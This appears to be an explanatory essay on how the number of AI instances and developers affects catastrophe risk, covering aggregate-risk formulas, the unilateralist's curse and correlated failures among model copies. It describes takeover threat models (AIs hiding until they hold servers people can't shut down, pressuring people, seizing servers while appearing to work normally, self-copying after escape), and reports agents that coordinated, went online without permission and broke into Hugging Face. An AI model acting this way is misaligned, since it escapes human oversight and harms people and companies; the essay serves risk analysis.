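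Speed is usually more useful than numbers. *How large of an army could you make* illustrates this with a problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. A billion people couldn't solve it in one second, but one person with a billion seconds, or 31 years, probably could. Research is also hard to divide among more people whenever one discovery depends on another. If λ, the exponent for adding researchers, is 0.4, fifty times as many researchers make progress only about five times as fast. Researchers who think fifty times as fast could in principle make progress fifty times as fast, if their experiments kept up.

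According to an inference in the reading guide, a fast system can do anything a comparable group can, at least as well. Groups benefit when their members take different approaches, but a fast system could try them one after another. Developers can't use all their chips to speed up one system, though, because a model normally has to finish one token before it starts the next. Past a certain point, extra chips can only run more instances.

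In *AGIs as collectives* (2020), Richard Ngo expects developers to make many copies of even a single AGI, because more copies do more useful work, and to connect the copies so that they can share what they learn. He compares this with human history, in which millions of humans together took over the world from the chimpanzees by building up a shared culture, though no single human was intelligent enough to do it alone.

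Ngo then compares such a collective with a single AGI that can do the same amount of high-level work:

- Efficiency. The parts of a single network train together and fit closely, while separate instances have to exchange messages. Ngo thinks a person with a brain twice as large would be much more intelligent than two ordinary people working together.
- Flexibility. A collective can change how its members work together much more easily than a single network can redesign itself.
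- Monitoring. People might find a collective easier to understand, because its members need a shared language. A commenter on the essay objected that efficiently compressed messages look like random noise to anyone who can't decode them.
- Retraining. When a group produces a result, it is hard to tell which members deserve the credit, so changing the group's goals by training may be harder.
- Goals. Members with different goals may pull against one another, which makes the group less single-minded. But competition among them could also push the whole group towards dangerous behaviour.

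Ngo doesn't conclude that either is safer in general. He expects the danger to depend mainly on how developers train the individual members.

### Could numbers be enough for a takeover?

Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, that AIs could overpower humanity even if none of them was more capable than a skilled person. His argument relies on the fact that training a model takes far more computing than running it. He assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ a second:

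10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

The computing power used to train the model could run about 300 million copies of it for a year, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more chips and could research how to use chips more efficiently, so their number might reach billions.

The initial figure depends heavily on how much computing each copy needs. *How large of an army could you make* assumes 10¹⁷ calculations a second per copy, which would reduce Karnofsky's 300 million copies to 300,000. His training run is also enormous by the standards of 2025. Epoch AI's estimate for the chips on which OpenAI ran its models is 10²⁵ calculations a day. At that rate, the chips would need about 270 years to do as much computing as the training run. If each copy needed only as much computing as Karnofsky assumes, they could run about 1.2 million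 copies at once. An AI population comparable in size to humanity would need far more chips, much better software, or both.

Karnofsky argues that people couldn't count on stopping the AIs by switching off their servers, because the AIs would wait until they had servers that people couldn't easily shut down. They might persuade or threaten people into renting some for them, or take over a company's servers while appearing to do their normal work. He also doubts that having many companies with rival AIs would protect anyone, because the AIs could cooperate with each other.

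Most of this depends on the AIs coordinating against humanity, which Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument. Three hundred million instances that each do their assigned work are no threat of this kind. Still, there is some evidence that instances can coordinate without being told to. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in 2026 in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents set up a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. This shows that a large group can organise itself around a task, but not that it would share a long-term goal of taking power.

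Keeping the number of instances low would not remove the danger either. Karnofsky considers a world in which people run only a few human-level AIs and most chips do other work. A single escaped AI could break into or rent some of those chips, copy itself, earn money and rent more. The number of copies the world's chips could support may therefore matter as much as the number running today.

### Why a bigger team can do worse

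Worker counts can overstate what additional instances contribute, because some instances may duplicate others' work. Two research teams that write the same paper add only one paper to human knowledge. Trammell also describes a limit on how many researchers can work usefully at once.

The limit is lower when instances think alike. Trammell points out that instances of one model share many biases, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. He considers this a severe weakness of current AI teams but not a permanent one, because neural networks are much easier to alter than brains, so developers should eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

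Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined research problem, to find out when additional agents start duplicating work. Existing experiments use much smaller groups. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams of up to four. They tested nine models on six kinds of task and organised the teams in four ways. In the first, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. In the second they debated, in the third they reported to a coordinator, and in the fourth they did both.

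| Task | Single agent's success rate | Change with the best kind of team | Change with the worst kind of team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The changes are relative, so an 81% gain in financial analysis means the success rate rose from 35% to 63%. The average effect across all tasks and team types was close to zero.

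Financial analysis gained the most because the work divides easily into parts. One agent could study the news, another a company's official filings and a third its operations, and a coordinator could then combine their findings. The Minecraft tasks were short sequences, such as looking up a recipe, placing the materials and making the object. Teams split these steps into separate jobs and used up their budget on messages between agents. Teams also tended to do worse when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, since they had less to gain and still had to coordinate.

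Kim and colleagues gave each team the same total computing budget as a single agent, so every new member left less for the others. They tested how best to organise a fixed amount of computing, whereas a developer that runs more instances usually adds to the total. The results therefore don't show that extra chips are useless. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may coordinate better. The difference between finance and Minecraft is more likely to last, because it comes from how the work can be divided.

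*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) tested teams of up to 32 agents on eight web applications, including an online shop and a library system. The title refers to the well-known observation that adding people to a software project can make the team less productive. Tokens per agent fell until the team had about eight members and then rose, so each agent added beyond that size increased total token use by more than the existing members' average. Communication is a likely reason, since eight agents form 28 pairs and 32 agents form 496.

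Teams of eight used the fewest tokens per agent, but eight may not be the best size, because this comparison did not measure whether larger teams built better applications or finished sooner. Wu and colleagues also designed a team in which a coordinator assigns specialised jobs and limits which agents communicate with each other. It matched other systems on quality and used a similar number of tokens, but took longer. Less communication therefore doesn't necessarily make a team faster, because members may have to wait for the coordinator.

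### When quantity can replace quality

Running more instances can make up for limited ability when the work divides into separate parts, each part is within an instance's ability, and good results are easy to recognise. One example is searching for a mathematical proof that a program can check. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one proof, and 500 attempts have a more than 99% chance.

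If nobody could check the results, 500 attempts would produce about five correct proofs and 495 wrong ones, and the group would still need a member with good enough judgement to pick out a correct one. More attempts don't help if every instance misses the same necessary idea. A group also can't try every possibility. Trammell calculates that storing every combination of a model's 10 trillion weights would take a structure far larger than the observable universe, even if each weight could take only two values.

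Chan and colleagues accept that even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. History doesn't settle whether they could. In a discussion of the reading guide, one commenter said there may be thousands of times as many trained composers today as in the eighteenth century, but not thousands of Mozarts. He concluded that adding more scientists achieves almost nothing. Others explained the same record differently, replying that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries and that general relativity can be invented only once.

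AI research meets these conditions only in part. A million instances could write code and analyse experiments in parallel, but they would have to share the chips that run the experiments, and they might all favour the same mistaken approach. Much of the work in the takeover Karnofsky describes divides more easily, such as searching for security flaws, earning money and contacting possible allies. The plan would get harder to keep secret as the group grew, because a single careless or unwilling instance could expose it.

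## Does each additional AI add to the chance of catastrophe?

In a takeover like the one Karnofsky describes, the instances have to cooperate. But more instances could increase the danger even if they never worked together, because any one of them might cause a disaster alone.

People raised this objection after Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was asked about his rival Anthropic in a January 2023 interview and said that "multiple AGIs in the world I think is better than one". One reader argued that if an AGI might end humanity on a whim or through carelessness, each additional independent instance raises the probability of disaster, until it is nearly certain.

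According to *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*, Altman had explained earlier in the interview that he hoped several AGIs would allow for different viewpoints and keep anyone from becoming too powerful. Elektor Magazine quotes a 2015 version of the argument, in which he expected many AIs to stop the occasional bad one, just as humans, who are mostly good, together restrain a "Dr. Evil". Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes him as still preferring "a trillion AIs of slightly superhuman intelligence" to one vastly more intelligent mind.

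### The formula behind the claim

Suppose each AI has a probability p of causing a catastrophe at some point while it runs. Its chance of not causing one is 1 − p. If the AIs are independent, the chance that none of them causes a catastrophe is 1 − p multiplied by itself once for each AI. The chance that at least one does is whatever remains:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The table uses a p of 1%.

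| Number of AIs (N) | Aggregate risk | Added by one more AI, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 0.99 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.90 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 0.00004 |

If each AI independently has a 1% chance of causing catastrophe, ten AIs are nearly ten times as risky as one, but a hundred are only about 63 times as risky. Each AI multiplies the chance of avoiding catastrophe by 0.99, so it is imprecise to say, as people sometimes do, that each one "multiplies" the risk. The risk rises almost in proportion to the number of AIs at first, then levels off as it approaches 100%.

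The total risk starts to level off when N × p gets close to 1. If p were one in a million, almost the same risks as in the table would apply to 10,000, 100,000, 1 million and 10 million AIs, respectively. Epoch AI's estimates imply that OpenAI could have run about 4.4 million instances of GPT-5 at once. To keep the total risk from that many independent instances below 1%, the risk from each would have to be below about one in 440 million.

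Some instances run for seconds and others for months, so it helps to include time. Let h be the hazard, meaning the risk per instance per year. In a short period Δt, all N instances together have a chance of about h × N × Δt of causing a catastrophe. Multiplying the chances of getting through many such periods gives, after t years:

aggregate risk = 1 − e^(−hNt)

For a given h, the aggregate risk depends only on the total number of instance-years. If h is one in 10,000, then 100 instances running for ten years have an aggregate risk of 9.5%, and so do 1,000 instances running for one year.

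In practice, both the number of AIs (N) and the yearly chance that each one causes a catastrophe (h) will change. Suppose N starts at 100 and doubles every year, and h starts at 1 in 10,000. After ten years, the total risk is 99.996% if h stays the same, but 9.5% if h halves every year. If h falls by three-quarters every year, the total risk never exceeds 2%, however long the doubling continues. So the claim that disaster becomes nearly certain depends on AI getting safer too slowly to offset its growing numbers.

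### What the formula assumes

The formula is correct as mathematics. Whether it describes AI depends on five assumptions:

- Every AI has the same p, which does not fall with experience.
- The AIs fail independently.
- A single failing AI is enough to cause a catastrophe.
- Nobody can stop it.
- The harm is irreversible.

The AIs don't all have the same p. An instance that corrects spelling has far fewer ways to do harm than one that manages a company's servers. Suppose 990 instances each have a risk of one in a million and ten others each have a risk of 5%. The aggregate risk is about 40%, and the 990 contribute less than a tenth of a percentage point. Removing one of the ten would lower the aggregate risk to about 37%, while adding another low-risk instance would barely change it.

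Experience should lower p, since developers correct the faults they find. But nobody can learn from a catastrophe that ends humanity, so developers have to learn from smaller failures, and a dangerous AI that behaved well until it had a good opportunity would not produce any. For the same reason, the millions of instances that have already run without a catastrophe are weak evidence that more capable successors will be safe. Most of those instances were also probably incapable of causing one.

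If the instances share a cause of failure, such as a fault in their common weights, their failures aren't independent, and the formula can greatly overstate the chance that at least one fails.

A catastrophe might also require several AIs to fail. If it required at least five, and each AI had an independent 1% chance of failing, the risk with 100 AIs would be about 0.3%, compared with 63% if one failure were enough. With 1,000 AIs, it would be 97%. This requirement protects people only while there are few AIs, and beyond that the risk grows much faster than the number of AIs. A single escaped AI might also meet the requirement by copying itself.

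If people or other AIs can stop some failures, p has to be multiplied by the share they miss. Stopping nine out of ten reduces a p of 1% to 0.1% and lowers the aggregate risk for 1,000 AIs from 99.996% to 63%, about the same as running 100 AIs without stopping any failures. Altman also expects additional AIs to help stop failures. If each new AI reduced the share of missed failures enough, adding AIs would reduce the aggregate risk.

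The last assumption is that a catastrophe is irreversible, so a single one settles the outcome. If people can recover from failures, they can suffer many, and the expected harm rises in proportion to N without levelling off. Altman (2025) makes a similar point about numbers in *The Gentle Singularity*, warning that a small misalignment can do a great deal of harm when hundreds of millions of people use the system. He also said in the 2023 interview that AGI safety needs new processes and standards because irreversible situations are so easy to imagine.

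### Which AIs should we count?

The answer also depends on whether N counts instances, models or developers. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo suggested that a million copies running at each of a few companies would amount to only about ten minds. If p is 1%, the aggregate risk of catastrophe is 9.6% for ten AIs and practically 100% for several million.

The probability p that a unit causes a catastrophe depends on whether the unit is a model or an instance. A model's p is the chance that any of its instances causes a catastrophe, so it already accounts for all of them. If a model runs as 10 million independent instances, each with a risk of one in a billion, the model's risk is about 1%. Counting ten such models therefore gives the same overall risk as counting their 100 million instances.

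A probability of disaster estimated for a whole company shouldn't be applied separately to each copy of its AI. Suppose someone reasonably guesses that a company building AGI has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, because its training method might instil the wrong goals. Running a million copies of the AI doesn't repeat the training, so it doesn't give each copy its own 1% chance. An extra copy more plausibly adds risk by bringing a new user, a new task and new opportunities to do harm.

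A new model involves a new training run, which could go wrong in its own way. A new developer adds not only a new model and training run but also a new group of people who decide what to build, how carefully to test it and when to release it.

### The unilateralist's curse

The claim is strongest when it is about the number of separate decision-makers. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group in which each member can launch a project that affects everyone. Each member wants what is best for everyone, and goes ahead if their own estimate of the project's value is above zero. Each estimate is the true value, V, plus a random error.

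Suppose the project is harmful, so V is negative. A member goes ahead by mistake if its error is large enough to push the estimate above zero. If F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x, the chance of this is p = 1 − F(−V), and the chance that at least one of N members goes ahead is:

1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − F(−V)^N

This is the same formula as before, with an error of judgement in place of a malfunction.

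For example, suppose several companies could each start a training run in which AI designs its successor without supervision, and that this would do more harm than good. Let the run's true value, V, be −1, and let the errors in the companies' estimates of V follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each company then has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the run worthwhile.

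| Companies able to start the run | Chance that at least one does |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

Every company in the table is well-meaning, unbiased and right 84% of the time, but the most optimistic one decides for everyone. As the group grows, the average of its estimates gets closer to the truth, but the highest estimate gets further from it. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) compares this to an auction, where the winner may have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less.

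Bostrom and colleagues give several historical cases. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in the nineteenth century, but it took only one. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin introduced some, thinking that a few could do little harm. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could produce an enormous explosion, and decided to tell nobody. He changed his mind when war broke out, because he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, and his disclosure set off Britain's bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

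### Would sensible developers hold back?

The unilateralist's curse applies to people who act on their own estimate without asking why nobody else has acted. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* considers what happens if they do ask. One group member's choice matters only if all the others hold back. If the others are following their own estimates, their restraint means they all think the project is harmful, and a sensible member should give their shared judgment more weight than its own.

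But if every member always held back for this reason, their inaction would no longer show what they thought of the project, and each would have reason to trust its own estimate again. In equilibrium, members who favour the project go ahead only some of the time. With 15 members who are each right 75% of the time, those in favour go ahead about 15% of the time. The table shows the results if good and harmful projects are equally likely and mistakes either way are equally bad.

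| How the 15 members decide | Chance that a harmful project goes ahead | Chance that a good project does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each follows its own estimate | 99% | Almost zero |
| Each allows for the others' restraint | 43% | 18% |
| They take a majority vote | 2% | 2% |

In the middle row, adding members would hardly change the 43%, so the risk no longer approaches 100%. But voting works far better because it uses every member's information.

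Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually manage the reasoning in the middle row. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* is more hopeful and cites a study of federal auctions in which companies allowed for the winner's curse impressively well. However, those companies were protecting their own money, whereas an AI developer that goes ahead too soon gains an advantage over its rivals while everyone shares the harm.

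Competition also discourages restraint, because a developer that expects a rival to go ahead anyway will conclude that holding back would achieve nothing and lose it the lead. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026) reports that Altman told staff in October 2026 that OpenAI could not afford to fall behind. The estimates in the first row may therefore be too low for AI companies, which have reasons to go ahead even when they suspect the project is harmful.

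*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends letting people act alone. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much recognised progress began with people their contemporaries opposed, but suggest that we may remember the successes better than the failures. Society can also abandon most failed experiments and keep the successful ones, but not after an irreversible catastrophe.

### If many people could build AGI

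Bergal (2020), in *AGI in a vulnerable world*, describes how the number of developers could become very large. In her scenario, a great many people are able to build unsafe AGI before anyone can build a safe one. She thinks this is particularly likely if:

- safe AGI is considerably harder to build than unsafe AGI
- progress depends more on software than on compute
- individuals' access to compute grows quickly, and unsafe AGI needs only a simple extension of existing techniques
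- organisations can't keep their software secret for long

The danger could remain even if somebody built safe AGI first, because that AGI might not be able to protect people from unsafe systems built later.

In a discussion of Bergal's essay, one commenter guessed that each person or group able to build unaligned AGI might have about a 1% chance of doing so, because laws or alarming accidents would make most of them careful. At that rate, it would take an average of about 100 capable groups before one built it, and the chance that at least one would do so passes 50% at 69 groups. Another commenter thought 1% was far too low. He had met two people who considered building AGI an important goal, and one had told him he was "prepared to walk over bodies" to do it. Two people are not a representative sample, but the curse depends on the least cautious developer, so an average can mislead.

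A different objection is that a few groups will be able to build AGI before many can. One of them probably will build it, and the world will then quickly become much safer or much more dangerous, so the number of groups that could have built it later hardly matters. The commenter who raised this allowed for exceptions. For instance, if a ban on AGI research held for years while chips kept improving, many groups might become able to build AGI at about the same time.

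The cost of the largest training runs keeps the number of leading developers low. But the price of running a model at any given level of ability has been falling at least ninefold a year, so many more organisations may soon be able to afford abilities that only a few companies can afford today. Theft could spread these abilities even sooner, since a thief who copies a model's weights doesn't have to pay for training. Bergal doubted that the leading organisations could protect their software from determined, well-funded thieves.

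### Why the argument is stronger for developers

One commenter on Bergal's essay argued that copies of an AGI would behave like a single agent, even if they had no information about one another. If so, a million copies would create few more independent chances of disaster than one copy. This objection applies much less to the number of developers, because developers hire different people, test their models differently and disagree about what is safe. They are not fully independent, since they read the same research and recruit one another's staff, but a company that decides not to release a dangerous model can't make that decision for its rivals.

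Each addition also matters more when there are few already. Once millions of instances are running, one more changes the risk very little on any version of the formula, but each new leading developer makes a noticeable difference when there are only a handful. In the training run example, a fifth company adds about eight percentage points to the risk, while a twentieth adds less than one. These figures assume that newcomers are as careful as the first companies. If they cut corners to catch up, each would add more.

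The developer version still depends on some of the formula's other assumptions, such as that one bad decision is enough for a catastrophe. This assumption fails if other people or AIs can contain a reckless developer's system.

### Fewer developers, or fewer separate decisions

The unilateralist's curse is a reason to make some decisions jointly. Bostrom and colleagues point to American microbiologists who agreed in 1974 to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms. The pause held until a conference in February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines for continuing.

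AI companies are now discussing similar ideas. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports three proposals that Altman described to his staff in October 2026. Huxiu summarises them as an international regulator like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which Altman favoured; a merger of the leading laboratories; and one company getting far enough ahead to stop all the others, which he opposed. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in late November, Altman and OpenAI's Greg Brockman called on laboratories to agree on limits to how intelligent AI gets, with safeguards required before each step up.

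Agreements that need every member to comply have a similar problem, because one member can spoil them. If ten developers agreed to a limit and each had an independent 95% chance of keeping to it, the chance that all ten would do so would be about 60%.

Cutting the number of developers to one would remove the problem of separate decisions but create a danger of concentrated power. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) lists a takeover by a few people as a separate catastrophe from losing control of AI. Revell (2026) reports in *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future* that Altman named the same two dangers in September 2026. Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, considers concentrated power the greatest risk and wants AI to be spread widely. The formula omits this danger because it includes only the ways an additional AI can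 do harm. If a monopoly were likely enough to end in tyranny, going from one developer to two could lower the total risk of catastrophe while making an accident more likely.

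## Do copies of a model fail together or separately?

The formula for independent instances fits copies of one model poorly because the copies share the same weights, including any faults in them. Their failures are therefore correlated, so if one instance fails, others are more likely to fail too. Correlation can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, depending on how many instances must fail to cause one.

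Suppose a developer runs 1,000 copies of a model, and each copy has a 1% chance of being dangerous. The expected number of dangerous copies is ten whether their faults are separate or shared, but the likely outcomes differ greatly.

If each copy's chance of being dangerous is independent of the others', there will almost always be between 3 and 20 dangerous copies among the 1,000. At least one is nearly certain, and a hundred is practically impossible. But if the danger depends only on whether training gave every copy the same bad goal, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 are dangerous and a 99% chance that none are. The table also includes a case in between.

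| What makes a copy dangerous | At least 1 | At least 10 | At least 100 | All 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Its own 1% chance, independent of the others | 99.996% | 54% | Less than 1 in 10⁶⁴ | Practically zero |
| An unknown chance, the same for every copy | 91% | 39% | 1 in 20,000 | Practically zero |
| One flaw that every copy has or lacks | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

If one dangerous copy is enough for a catastrophe, for example by giving someone a working design for a pathogen, correlation cuts the risk from near certainty to 1%. If a catastrophe takes a hundred copies working together, as in the takeover Karnofsky describes, correlation raises the risk from practically zero to 1%. With these numbers, correlation increases the risk when a catastrophe requires 19 or more copies. Copies with the same flaw might also cooperate more easily, since they would probably have the same goal.

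### An unknown risk that every copy shares

In the middle row, the developer doesn't know the probability p that a copy of its model is dangerous. Every copy has the same p, and for any given p the copies are independent. One way to express the developer's uncertainty is a Beta(1,99) distribution, which gives each possible value of p a weight of 99(1 − p)^98. The average value of p is still 1%, but there is a 37% chance that p is above 1% and a 0.6% chance that it is above 5%.

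For a given p, the chance that none of N copies is dangerous is (1 − p)^N. Averaging this over all the possible values of p gives:

chance that none is dangerous = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^N × 99(1 − p)^98 dp = 99 / (N + 99)

aggregate risk = N / (N + 99)

The risk for ten copies is 9.2%, barely lower than the 9.6% for independent copies. For 100 copies it is 50% instead of 63%, and for 1,000 it is 91%.

The risk grows more slowly here because each harmless copy is evidence that p, the chance that a copy is dangerous, is low. After N harmless copies, the chance that the next one is dangerous is 1 / (N + 100), so after 900 it has fallen from 1% to 0.1%. If we had known from the start that p was 1%, the 900 harmless copies would not have changed our estimate. This reasoning works only if we would have noticed a dangerous copy.

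With enough copies, N / (N + 99) still approaches 100%, because a Beta(1,99) distribution gives zero probability to a perfectly safe model (p = 0). If that probability were 50%, the aggregate risk could never exceed 50%, however many copies ran. The argument that enough copies make disaster nearly certain therefore depends on training always leaving some danger in every copy.

### Programs that fail on the same inputs

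Engineers faced this problem long before language models. Some safety-critical systems, such as the flap controls of the Airbus A310, run two programs that different people wrote to do the same job. With three programs, the system can take a majority vote. If each program fails on one input in 1,000, and the failures are independent, a majority will fail on about three inputs in a million.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. After passing 200 initial tests, the programs ran on a million random cases. Each was right more than 99% of the time, and six were never wrong. But two or more programs failed together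 on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

The programmers had made some of the same mistakes. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot about 180. About half of the faults involved at least two programs, often from different universities, so the students' shared teachers can't be the whole explanation. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others for everyone.

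Supporters of the voting method attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answered them. The original paper had acknowledged that one small program may not represent others, and that extra versions could still help, though less than the theory predicted. A follow-up by Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor changes to the programmers' working environment would do little to reduce shared faults.

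*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. It used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the initial tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of the million test cases, whereas 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Many of the agents had confused the circle through three points with the smallest circle containing them, which is sometimes smaller.

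Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 cases for single programs to 131 for groups of three. The worst single program failed on 10,469 cases and the worst group on 419. A majority vote corrects a mistake that only one program makes, but not one that two of the three share.

The programs in that experiment came from many different models. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) also examined programs that all came from one model. Across 224 programming problems, a vote among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When one model had written all five, the figure was 24%. Rewording the request made almost no difference. Failures overlapped even more on unusual inputs, such as the largest values a program had to handle, so tests on ordinary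 inputs may make copies look more independent than they are.

### Do models from different companies make the same mistakes?

Models can make the same errors even when they come from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with four options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third of the time expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

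Two accurate models will often agree because both answer most questions correctly. If each is right 90% of the time and they are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure of similarity that corrects for this chance agreement and applied it to 130 models. More capable models still made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Harder questions explained little of the trend.

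Later studies found similar overlaps in other kinds of work. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, while those of human forecasters usually correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the others sometimes outvoted it.

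The trend towards more similar mistakes may not hold everywhere. In Nogueira and colleagues' programming tests, the strongest models had the most distinctive failures. All of these studies measured wrong answers rather than dangerous behaviour, and two models could misjudge the same legal question without both having a harmful goal. The studies are therefore better evidence that models share blind spots than that they would act against people together.

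Even a good measurement of how often pairs of models fail together doesn't settle how often all of them do. Suppose three models each fail on half of all questions, and each pair fails together on a quarter, exactly as independence predicts. If they were fully independent, all three would fail on an eighth of the questions. But the same figures are compatible with two other patterns:

- On every question, either none of the models fails or exactly two do, with the four possible outcomes equally likely. All three never fail together.
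- On every question, either exactly one model fails or all three do, again with the four outcomes equally likely. All three fail together on a quarter of the questions.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this point in general and finds signs that it matters in practice. In one test, all 67 models failed on 5.2% of the mathematics problems, more than twice the 2.3% that Chen predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. That 5.2% is only 17 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, relying on correlations between pairs could lead people to underestimate the probability of a catastrophe that requires many AIs to fail at once.

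Shared blind spots also make agreement less reassuring. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that when several AIs with the same weakness check a piece of work, their shared failure to spot a fault looks like confirmation that the work is sound. Suppose each AI misses a certain kind of fault 10% of the time. Three AIs that err independently would all miss it once in 1,000 cases, but three with identical blind spots would all miss it once in ten, and adding more of the same AIs would not help.

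### How many opinions do thirty copies have?

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) measured how much copies of a single model differ, using 2.5 million answers from 15 models to questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. On each question, the copies' answers scattered independently around an average, but that average was usually wrong, and every copy shared its error. This shared error accounted for about 91% of the variation in error.

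This is the same structure as the unknown p in the earlier example, where the copies are independent once we know what they have in common. A standard formula converts the shared part, ρ (rho), into the number of independent answers that N copies are worth:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With a ρ of 0.906, thirty copies provide the equivalent of 1.1 independent answers, and so do a million. Averaging thirty copies' answers reduced the error by only 1.7%. Three rounds of debate removed 93% of the copies' disagreement but left their shared error almost unchanged. Thirty different models would provide the equivalent of about 1.7 independent answers.

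These were fairly small models, and every copy got the same question in almost the same words. In ordinary use, a million copies work on a million different tasks. A weakness in the weights affects each copy only when it meets a situation that triggers the weakness, so the failures may be spread over months and look like separate accidents. The copies would fail at the same moment only if the trigger reached all of them together, such as through a change to the instructions the developer gives every copy.

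### Why a failure can strike one copy

Copies of a model can behave differently even on the same task. A model usually chooses each token partly at random, and in a long task one early choice can change what follows. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes how an agent that repeats a task under identical conditions may reach a different result, or the same result through different steps.

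Results can differ widely between runs of the same model. In *AgentLens* (2026), one model attempted 32 programming scenarios five times each. It passed 15 of them every time and failed one every time, but its results on the other 16 varied. The testers chose a middling model because they expected its results to vary, so stronger models may be more consistent. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that another agent passed 24 tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 12 of them every time. Differences between runs of the same task accounted for nearly a quarter of the variation in its scores. That is more than twice the share in Fortuna and Bertalanič's estimation questions, perhaps because small differences have more time to grow in long tasks.

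Whether a copy fails also depends on what people ask it. Each request has its own probability of producing a given harmful behaviour, such as help with making a dangerous chemical. A trial with a few thousand requests may contain none that are likely to produce it, while a public service that handles billions may receive many. A developer can therefore run a model safely for a long time and still see a first failure in a single instance. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that the highest probabilities in a small sample rise predictably as the sample grows. This let them forecast some rare behaviours for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested.

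A flaw can be present in every copy but appear in only some. Suppose training has a 10% chance of leaving a flaw in a model, and the flaw gives each copy a separate 10% chance of being dangerous. The average risk per copy is still 1%, as in the table. With 1,000 copies, the chance of at least one dangerous copy is about 10%, and the chance of at least 100 is about 5%. Both figures are higher than in the table's bottom row, where the flaw affects every copy or none. So for the same average risk, some variation between copies can make a large joint failure more likely.

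Copies can also fail together because they influence one another. Of the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that found one another in July 2026, about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*. How far such behaviour spreads depends on how many others each misbehaving copy draws in. If each draws in 0.5 others on average, one initial failure leads to an average of two misbehaving copies in total. If each draws in 0.9, the average is ten. Above one, the behaviour can spread through most of the population, even if the initial failures were rare and independent.

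### Flaws that pass from one model to the next

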